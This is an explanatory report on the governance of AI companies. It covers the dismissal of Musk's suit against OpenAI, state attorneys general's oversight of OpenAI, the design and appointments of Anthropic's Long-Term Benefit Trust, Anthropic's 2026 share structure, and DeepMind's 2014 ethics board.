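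Musk wanted the court to undo the reorganisation and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He also sought an order making OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, gave a lower figure. Wazzan traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what Musk gave, Schrager wrote in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper. Wazzan had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted to say the jury had finished.

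On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Musk sued in 2024, which puts the cut-off in 2021. By then, OpenAI's capped-profit company was two years old and Microsoft had already invested its first $1 billion.

The jury only advised the court, because a judge decides claims of this kind. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding that day and dismissed the claims. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

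OpenAI won because the jury found Musk's claims too late, so the verdict did not decide whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that jurors first had to decide whether the charitable trust claim was too late and, if it was, to skip the question of whether anyone had broken the trust. The same procedure applied to the unjust enrichment claim. Jurors therefore never considered Microsoft's role, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes.

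Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The day after the verdict, Musk asked Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the dismissed claims. Other parts of the case were still open, and a party normally has to wait for the whole case to end before appealing. As of 10 August 2026, according to Mondaq, she had not ruled on the request and he had not filed a notice of appeal. DW reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact.

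In the remaining claims, Musk and his AI company xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed rivals, for example by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing them. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given how fierce competition in AI is. OpenAI has countersued Musk and xAI, alleging unfair competition. In July, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, which could end it without any court ruling on the mission.

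### Who can enforce a charity's mission

Donors normally have no right to oversee a charity, because their money belongs to the charity once they give it, so Musk had to argue that his gifts created a trust. Donors can attach conditions in a written agreement, but without one they usually can't sue. Members of the public usually can't sue either, even though the charity exists for their benefit. If they could, anyone could take OpenAI to court, because its mission is to benefit all of humanity.

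The state attorney general is responsible for enforcing a charity's legal obligations. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice says are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, wherever the charity was incorporated. A charity's own directors can usually sue too, but that is little help when they all agree.

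Jennings and Bonta can therefore act if the Foundation's directors neglect their duty, for instance by keeping company directors who undermine the mission or by allowing a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Under the agreements, OpenAI Group must publish a report on its mission at least once a year, which Delaware's statute doesn't require. Senior company executives must be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. If OpenAI breaks the memorandum, California can take it to court in San Francisco. The verdict against Musk was about his own delay, so it doesn't settle what an attorney general could claim.

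Shareholders who own at least 2% of the stock can sue separately, and the Foundation owns far more than that. But it would have little need to sue directors it can dismiss, and most of its own board members are among those directors.

Relying on attorneys general has drawbacks. They are elected politicians with many other cases, and few of their lawyers know much about AI. They also care about their states' economies. Several paragraphs of California's memorandum cover the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep both headquarters in the state. An official who wants a company to stay may hesitate to punish it. Still, Jennings and Bonta forced concessions that donors, former employees and the public had no legal standing to demand, and did so without a trial.

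### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, the IPO was expected in the first half of that year (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

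Selling shares to the public would not in itself end the Foundation's control. New investors would dilute its stake of about 22%, which would make it somewhat easier for others to remove a director, but they would get no say in appointing one. The Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors only if it gave up its Class N shares or agreed to change their rights.

Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the shares, and most of its members are also directors of the company. The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or any material cut in the rights of the Class N shares. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the proposal. But he has no veto, so he would have to persuade a court to block a change he opposed.

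Investors may have enough leverage to ask for such a change. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade, and its annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). It has also had to cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion. Its need for money leaves it in a weak position to refuse investors' terms. However, Anthropic listed in November with a trust electing most of its board, so investors will evidently accept unusual structures.

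A listing would also make the financial loss from a cautious decision visible in the daily share price. At OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 22% stake is worth about $275 billion. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a major release and the shares fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose more than $27 billion on paper, which is more than the $25 billion it has promised to spend on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The committee's members may not take that loss into account, but they would know about it, as would the employees and investors whose own shares had fallen.

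At a conference in Menlo Park in November, Altman said that OpenAI would go public sooner or later, but that being a public company had real disadvantages when crucial decisions about safety were being made, according to Libero's *OpenAI, Altman*. He also said that some things are easier to manage in a private company.

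## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before the stock market listing

All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Dario Amodei wrote most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME. When they started Anthropic in 2021, they chose a different structure from OpenAI's, with no nonprofit above the company. Instead they gave an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the right to elect and remove a growing share of the directors. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, about seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. No public record shows the Trust removing a director or overruling managers, so the evidence about its strength comes from its rules and appointments.

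### Ties to effective altruism

Three of the movement's largest donors invested early in Anthropic: Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and, through FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its roughly 8% stake to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That price valued Anthropic at about $11 billion, less than a hundredth of its value when it listed in November 2026.

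The movement also had a link to Anthropic's board. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the board had four members in July 2023: Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, the venture capitalist Yasmin Razavi, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance. Muehlhauser held his seat as the representative of investors in the Series A, an early funding round, and Open Philanthropy itself had no right to the seat.

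Other ties are personal. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. Amanda Askell, an early employee, was once married to William MacAskill. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the movement's pledge to give away a tenth of their income.

The company's leaders have nonetheless played down the connection. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the label, which she thought was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that the movement was "not a theme of the organization". Many effective altruists thought this was evasive, given who had funded the company and who worked there. One Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement said the quotations were misleading, and that the company was far closer to effective altruism than almost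 any other large firm, though much less close than the movement's own organisations.

Amodei may well not consider herself a member, but her statement is a poor measure of the movement's influence on Anthropic, which also came through investors, recruits and the first members of the Trust. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists, so these ties have not guaranteed the company the movement's support.

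### How the Trust works

Anthropic has planned for such a body since its founding in 2021. Its Series A documents that year provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In the meantime, the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. The committee became a trust, and after the Series C funding round in 2023 Anthropic created Class T shares, which only the Trust can hold, cannot be sold and pay no dividends.

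Anthropic says it created the Trust because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of a public benefit corporation. The Trust adds "a different kind of stockholder", which has votes but no interest in the share price. Anthropic expects the Trust to concentrate on extreme events, for example by giving managers reason to test a future model for catastrophic risks before they try to be first to market. It does not expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

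The Trust has the same purpose as the company, however, so the trustees' duty is not to safety alone. Morley and colleagues write that trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. The mission has changed slightly. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic promised in its 2021 certificate of incorporation to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's "long term benefit". Under either wording, a trustee would have trouble justifying a halt to all commercial work. At OpenAI, by contrast, directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

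The Trust is meant to have five voting trustees. They own no Anthropic stock and receive what Vox calls "modest" pay. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees choose their own successors. They must consult the company's directors and chief executive about candidates, but executives can't veto their choice. Terms last one year, so that trustees regularly reassess one another. This lets them quickly replace a member who does no work, but also one who keeps disagreeing with them.

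Trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. It must also notify the Trust before certain major actions. For a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half of the voting power, the notice period is five calendar days, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. That would give part-time trustees very little time to study a takeover and replace directors who supported it.

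The Trust was to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised enough money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. The founders thought that a young company works best with few people to consult and needs more checks as its effects on society grow. The delay also gave them time to correct mistakes in what they called an experiment.

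### What the Trust cannot do

Two weeks after OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee, even once it had appointed three of five directors (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)*). The prospectus for the 2026 listing doesn't give the Trust direct power to dismiss CEO Dario Amodei either, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Trust also has no vote on whether to train or release a model.

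The Trust could still bring about a dismissal in two steps. Trustees who had lost confidence in Amodei could ask their appointees to remove him, and replace any who refused. Four votes would be enough on a board of seven. This would take longer than Altman's dismissal and involve more people, who might object or warn Amodei. But the trustees and directors would face the same threats from staff and investors that defeated OpenAI's board.

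That explains why informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic could have a similar crisis. TIME reports that the company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could. Both were partly right, because no outside body can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive overnight, but a board majority chosen for its commitment to a mission may one day turn against him.

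Israel also told TIME that the public benefit form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The Trust can therefore choose directors who want to use that flexibility, but it can't order them to use it.

### Who has served on the Trust

The first trustees all had some link to effective altruism, although the links varied in strength. Since then the trustees have mostly chosen people from national security, law and economics.

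| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Main role | Known tie to effective altruism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | First head of a think tank launched by Open Philanthropy |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to early 2024 | Alignment researcher | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy and a frequent writer on the movement's forums |
| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | GiveWell has long supported her charity |
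| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US when appointed | Later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Neil Buddy Shah | From 2023, and still chair in July 2026 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | From June 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Not known as a member |
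| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 to the second half of 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court | Not known as a member |
| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Not known as a member |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | Not known as a member |

Vox noted in 2023 that the trustees seemed to come disproportionately from the effective altruism movement. TheWrap counted at least two with ties to it, Christiano and Robinson. The count is higher if it includes trustees whose organisations received effective altruist funding, but Bahl's work on global poverty is little evidence of her views on AI.

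In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms and Cuéllar had joined. This left Shah as the only trustee with a known link to effective altruism, through a charity evaluator. Fontaine had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, and Anthropic presented his appointment as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. Bernanke joined on 9 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026). Stubbs's arrival was announced on 21 October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

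The Trust has also been short of members. Based on published appointments, it had fewer than five trustees from Matheny's departure until at least July 2026. It had only three for more than a year after Christiano left, and again between January and July 2026. Anthropic listed four after Bernanke joined. A part-time body that can use the company's resources may manage with three people, but each departure then removes a third of its members, along with their judgement and experience.

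Anthropic announced that Cuéllar had left the Trust to become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of policy and government relations. He had been one of only three trustees when the Trust secured its board majority that April. Nothing suggests that he had the job in mind then. But a ban on owning stock removes only one kind of financial interest, and a trustee who might like to work for Anthropic still has a reason not to antagonise its managers. A waiting period between leaving the Trust and joining the company would reduce that incentive.

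### The directors it appointed

The Trust filled its seats well behind schedule. Vox expected it to elect its first director in autumn 2023. Anthropic had already reached the fundraising milestones, so the certificate allowed the Trust to elect a second director in July 2024 and a third that November.

| Director | Appointed | Seat available to the Trust | Approximate delay | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
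| Jay Kreps | May 2024 | Autumn 2023 | 8 months | Co-founder and head of the data company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | May 2025 | July 2024 | 10 months | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | February 2026 | November 2024 | 15 months | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and a White House official in Trump's first term |
| Vas Narasimhan | April 2026 | Not part of the original five-seat plan | Not applicable | Physician and head of the drug company Novartis |

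When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it confirmed that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (Buntz, 2026) dates the appointment to 14 April. Three of the board's seven members at the time, the Amodeis and Razavi, had been directors before the Trust elected anyone, so the Trust must have chosen the other four. These include Liddell, although Anthropic (2026) did not specify who had elected him when he joined.

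The delay doesn't show that the company obstructed the Trust. The trustees had the right to elect directors and may have wanted more time, or may have had trouble recruiting while the Trust was short of trustees. The Trust also gained its majority within the four years Anthropic had promised. But when it became entitled to three of five seats in November 2024, Kreps was the only director it had chosen. Directors elected by stockholders kept control of the board for more than a year longer than the certificate required, during a period of rapid growth.

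The board's expansion also suited the founders. Under the plan Vox described, the seats held by Muehlhauser and Daniela Amodei would both pass to the Trust. Muehlhauser left, but Amodei remained a director as the board expanded to seven. The Trust still got a majority, with four of seven seats instead of three of five, and neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei had to leave the board.

None of the four appointees has a known tie to effective altruism. Shah credited Bahl and Robinson, trustees close to the movement, with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings, both prominent businessmen. Critics within the movement complain that they see little sign that Hastings, for example, was concerned about catastrophic risks from AI before he joined.

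The Trust chose directors with useful experience. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can keep a product off the market, and Liddell knows large companies and government. But none of the four made his career in AI safety, and directors who can't judge a technical claim must rely on the managers they oversee. OpenAI's nonprofit board now includes Christiano, who left Anthropic's Trust two years earlier.

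### Could investors overrule the Trust?

The most persistent doubt about the Trust concerns a clause that lets stockholders change it without the trustees' agreement. The trustees and stockholders can also change it together, and before the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, the trustees and the board could do so. Morley and colleagues describe the stockholders' power to act alone as a "failsafe" that protects investors against the trustees. In 2023 neither they nor Anthropic published the size of the stockholder majority required.

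*Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which Zach Stein-Perlman published on his website AI Lab Watch, based its case on that gap. Stein-Perlman argued that if a few large investors could reach the threshold, they could abolish the Trust as soon as it did something they disliked. Amazon and Google seemed the most likely to do so, since they had supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic had raised in a year. They might never need to use the clause, because trustees who knew about it could avoid provoking them. He also thought Anthropic was probably hiding a weak arrangement, because it would lose almost nothing by publishing the threshold.

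He then obtained the certificate of incorporation from the State of Delaware. Under the version in force in 2024, stockholders could approve a change to the Trust's rights in two ways, both of which would become harder from November 2025. Neither way counted the votes of Class T shares or non-voting preferred stock.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups each agree | A majority of the founders' voting common shares, of the Series A shares and of the other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A shares and 75% of the other voting preferred shares |
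| All voting shares together | 75% of the votes | 85% of the votes |

The first method gives the founders a veto. Outside investors can avoid that veto only by using the second method, which any group with more than 15% of the votes can block. The seven founders owned about a tenth of Anthropic's shares at the listing, too few to block the second method alone if every share had carried a vote. But some of the investors' shares carried no vote, so the founders' portion of the vote was probably larger. The clause therefore looks less useful to Amazon and Google against the Trust than Stein-Perlman first feared. It protects the Trust best while the founders support it, and much less if both they and the investors stop supporting it.

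The certificate also requires the votes of at least 75% of the directors to change the Trust's rights in it, as AI Lab Watch found. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so at least three of the four directors appointed by the Trust would have to agree to weaken it. The Trust could replace them if it learned of the plan in time. Stein-Perlman thought this gave the Trust "tons of protection" against changes to the certificate. He was less sure about the Trust Agreement, a separate contract he had not seen, which might contain easier ways to limit the trustees.

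Stein-Perlman worried about one term of that agreement, which lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust. This sounded like a way for investors to control the trustees. A commenter pointed out that every purpose trust needs someone to enforce it. Another suggested that the minimum holding period might be meant to keep out raiders who buy shares to end the safety commitments. Stein-Perlman later heard from an independent adviser that such terms are normal in Delaware and matter only if trustees break the rules. He also tentatively concluded that the voting thresholds were reasonable. But the right to enforce the Trust still belongs to the company and its investors, who are unlikely to sue trustees for being too lenient with the company.

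Others objected to the word "powerless". One commenter saw a less than 5% chance that investors could trivially stop the Trust from doing its job, for instance by a simple majority. He argued that an American president is not powerless just because Congress can override a veto. A second commenter asked whether OpenAI's board had been powerless to remove Altman, since it had the legal right and failed anyway. The first commenter replied that the board might have won in slightly different circumstances, and that prediction markets had put the chance of Altman's return below 50% for much of that week. The second answered that the odds only reflected how little the traders knew about Microsoft and the staff.

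Another possible, more innocent explanation for the secrecy is that Anthropic feared publicity about a strong Trust would alarm customers and investors who had just watched OpenAI nearly collapse. But its biggest investors presumably already knew the terms, and Dario Amodei had talked openly about the Trust's independence.

Scholars now debate whether the override is a good thing rather than whether it exists. Fortune (2026) describes a paper that considers Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though the structure has not resolved the tension between mission and profit. The paper identifies the investors' power to end the arrangement by supermajority as the key difference between the two. Investors could use this power to protect the company from trustees who behaved recklessly or stopped doing their job, but the same vote could also remove trustees who were right about a danger that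 investors preferred to ignore.

Trustees facing an override would still have some leverage. They could resign and explain why, as Stein-Perlman recognised. Anthropic recruits staff and wins customers partly on its reputation for safety, and a public warning from a former chair of the Federal Reserve would be hard to dismiss as activism.

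## Who controls Anthropic after its 2026 stock market listing

The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 can't outvote its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders choose the rest and can decide the outcome of any ordinary shareholder vote. Anthropic calls this arrangement "novel" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

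Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had set nine days earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reported that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price.

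### The five classes of shares

| Class | Holder | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose | None |
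| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon and Google can therefore profit from their Class N stock, but only the people they sell it to can vote with it.

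### How four people can decide a shareholder vote

Any four of Anthropic's seven co-founders can defeat a shareholder proposal, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The co-founders decide by majority, with one vote each, how Founder LLC casts its entire 50.1% of the vote. If a pension fund proposed that Anthropic publish the agreement governing the Trust, the support of every Class A share would give the proposal only 49.9%. It would fail if four co-founders opposed it, even if the other three supported it.

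Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that issuing new stock can't dilute the Class F share. If four founders each kept only the 2% of their stock required to vote, together they would own about 0.15% of Anthropic's outstanding shares.

Public shareholders clearly gain power only when no majority of the founders agrees. The Class F votes then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. This can't happen if all seven founders vote yes or no, but if one has left or abstains, the other six can tie. If Class A holders then favoured the pension fund's proposal by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would split the same way and the proposal would pass.

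The Class F share has no fixed end date, but it disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. If only three remain, two of them could direct the share, and those two could be Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela. So far, founders who leave are not replaced. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in the prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he has no vote in the LLC.

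### Who fills the seats on the board

The board had seven seats in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong (loops, 2026). On a board of that size, the Trust fills four seats, on which Class A holders have no vote, and the founders' vote decides the other three. If all the Class A holders backed the same three rival candidates, they would cast 49.9% of the votes, and Founder LLC would elect its own three with 50.1%.

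Outside investors no longer control any board seat. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The founders now have the deciding vote on every seat the Trust doesn't fill.

The Trust has not always filled the seats it controls. Jay Kreps, its first appointee, resigned in May 2026, about a month after the Trust's directors had become a majority. By early October, more than four months later, the trustees had not replaced him. The Trust still controlled a majority of the seats, but it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and stockholders had chosen the other three. The certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he would have decided an even split over releasing a model.

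Beyond choosing directors, the trustees can mainly offer advice, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). But with all four seats filled, their appointees could dismiss Amodei, and the founders could not vote those directors out, because only the Trust can remove them. The founders also could not sell the company on their own, because a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. The Trust's directors could block a sale in the board vote, and the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

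### Could anyone still overrule the Trust?

Before the listing, critics worried that large investors could vote to weaken the Trust. According to loops, the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 did not let them do this alone. Converting the Trust's stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of stock. loops presumed that the trust agreement contained the power to override the Trust instead. As of October, Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement, which might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

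The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do so. On his reading, Amazon and Google matter much less than critics once feared, at least as long as they hold Class N stock. But most of the power to overrule the trustees would belong to people who run the company or work for it, even though the trustees are supposed to oversee how the company is run.

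Employees vote through their Class E shares, and Mowshowitz describes their votes as almost entirely proportional to the stock each has pledged to charity. That could give effective altruists influence out of proportion to their numbers, since early employees hold the most stock and dozens of current and former staff have signed the movement's giving pledge. Any estimate of their share of the Class E vote is still a guess.

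Needing the employees' support limits the founders, but perhaps not by much. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Sam Altman in 2023, and Anthropic's employees might well back founders they know against trustees they have hardly met. They would be a stronger check if the founders wanted to weaken the Trust to drop a safety commitment that the staff cared about. Class E, which gives the employees their votes, would expire with Class F, the founders' special share.

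Anthropic also planned for the Trust losing its Class T share. If the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to a Reuters story on KSL. That is a much weaker safeguard than the Trust, because it leaves directors to balance profit against the mission. If the Trust's seats became ordinary ones while the Class F share still existed, the founders would presumably use their 50.1% to fill those seats too.

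### What changes when the founders leave

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, with one group standing for election each year for a three-year term. Such boards were once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, but most large American companies now elect every director annually, which makes it easier for shareholders to demand changes.

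On a board of seven, the groups might have two, two and three members. As long as the Trust elected four directors, outside shareholders could win at most three seats, however long they waited. The staggered terms would matter more if the Trust's share had lapsed as well. A bidder would then need four seats to control the board but could win at most three at one annual meeting, so a takeover would take at least two. The delay would give the existing directors time to find another buyer or persuade shareholders to reject the bid, but it would protect bad directors equally well.

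### Committees and the "controlled company" exemption

Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of its board. Controlled companies can skip some of the exchange's rules, including the one requiring independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on its nominating and corporate governance committee.

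Nominating committees normally propose candidates for director, so Daniela Amodei's seat on Anthropic's committee lets her help pick candidates for the board seats that the Trust doesn't fill. She can then vote on them as one of the seven members of Founder LLC. The Trust was meant to provide independent oversight of managers, but its control of the board also creates the exemption that lets a manager sit on this committee. The exemption has had limited effect elsewhere. Independent directors make up a majority of the board and fill the audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express.

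Anthropic has also created a safety and risk committee. When the company filed its prospectus, the members were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust had appointed both, so it could replace them if it thought they were too lenient. But with only two members, either one can block a decision. The committee's powers depend on what the board delegates to it, whereas OpenAI's equivalent committee has explicit power to stop a release.

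### Who can now sue over the mission

The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue Anthropic's directors over the balance between profit and mission, because Delaware's ownership threshold for such a suit fell from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. At $83 a share, that is about 24,100 shares, so 241 people with 100 shares each could sue together.

The price of a 2% stake depends on which shares are counted. Including stock that employees and others may still receive, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so 2% was worth about $30 billion. Under the statute, only outstanding shares count. Observer put the company's value on that basis at about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, or $1.09 trillion at $83, which makes 2% worth about $22 billion. On either count, the listing cut the required stake by a factor of more than ten thousand.

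A lawsuit would still be hard to win, but it might uncover documents or embarrass the board. It could also push the company away from what safety advocates want, because a hedge fund with $2 million of stock can argue that the directors gave up too much profit as easily as an employee can argue that they took too much risk. The Trust couldn't meet the threshold with its single share, which has no market price, but it can replace the directors it appointed without going to court.

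### Protection from shareholders, and from accountability

The structure protects Anthropic very well against a hostile takeover. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's seats. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned investors the arrangement could hinder unwanted mergers and attempts to remove directors. This is a risk for investors, but people who fear that a careless or hostile buyer could get hold of an advanced model will see it as the structure's main attraction.

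This arrangement also lets directors accept a lower share price. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warned its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Shareholders who lost money on such a decision at an ordinary listed company could try to vote out the board, but Anthropic's directors have to worry only about the Trust and the founders.

Some evidence suggests that founder control doesn't have to hurt investors. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that technology companies listing with more than one class of stock since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points, according to Lichtenberg. But founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms, so those companies might have done well anyway. Share returns also don't measure whether founders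 protected anyone other than investors.

Shareholders can also push for more safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Meta had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise such concerns at its annual meetings. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar safety proposal about Claude as easily as one demanding faster releases.

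Defenders can answer that Anthropic spreads power among seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk, and that even the founders don't control most of Anthropic's board. The seven have also stayed together for more than five years, and Anthropic describes them in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". But working so closely for so long may have given them the same blind spots, and each held about $20 billion of stock at the offer price. Their pledges to give most of it away reduce their financial motive but don't remove it. The trustees have no such stake, but they choose their own successors, so the public can't vote them out.

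Voting rights also don't reduce Anthropic's bills. The company had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, Observer reports. Its annualised revenue at the end of October was about $81 billion. If holding back a model cost Anthropic a quarter of its sales, the remaining $61 billion wouldn't cover those payments, let alone salaries. For a while, it could draw on its reserves, which included about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and on the additional $85 billion or so it expected from the listing and the sale to its partners.

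## Google DeepMind and xAI, where mission safeguards were refused or dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic had or planned mission-driven structures before they received most of their investors' money. DeepMind's founders asked for one while selling the London laboratory to Google in 2014, then tried for years to get a stronger one, without success. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, registered as a benefit corporation in March 2023 and ended that status in May 2024.

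Google DeepMind and xAI have weaker ties to effective altruism than OpenAI or Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who later backed Anthropic, was an early investor in DeepMind. At xAI, Fan and Nguyen trace the connection to one adviser, Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. These ties are weak evidence of the movement's influence, so the two cases suggest that people mostly outside it also saw value in such safeguards, or at least in announcing them.

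### The ethics board in the 2014 sale

Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported on 26 January 2014 that Google had agreed to set up a board to prevent abuse of DeepMind's technology. The sale price was around $500 million, and the board was reportedly a condition of the deal, according to Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It*. DeepMind had pushed for the board. It would decide how Google could use the technology, according to SlashGear's *Google's acquisition of AI startup DeepMind reportedly leads to ethics board plans*.

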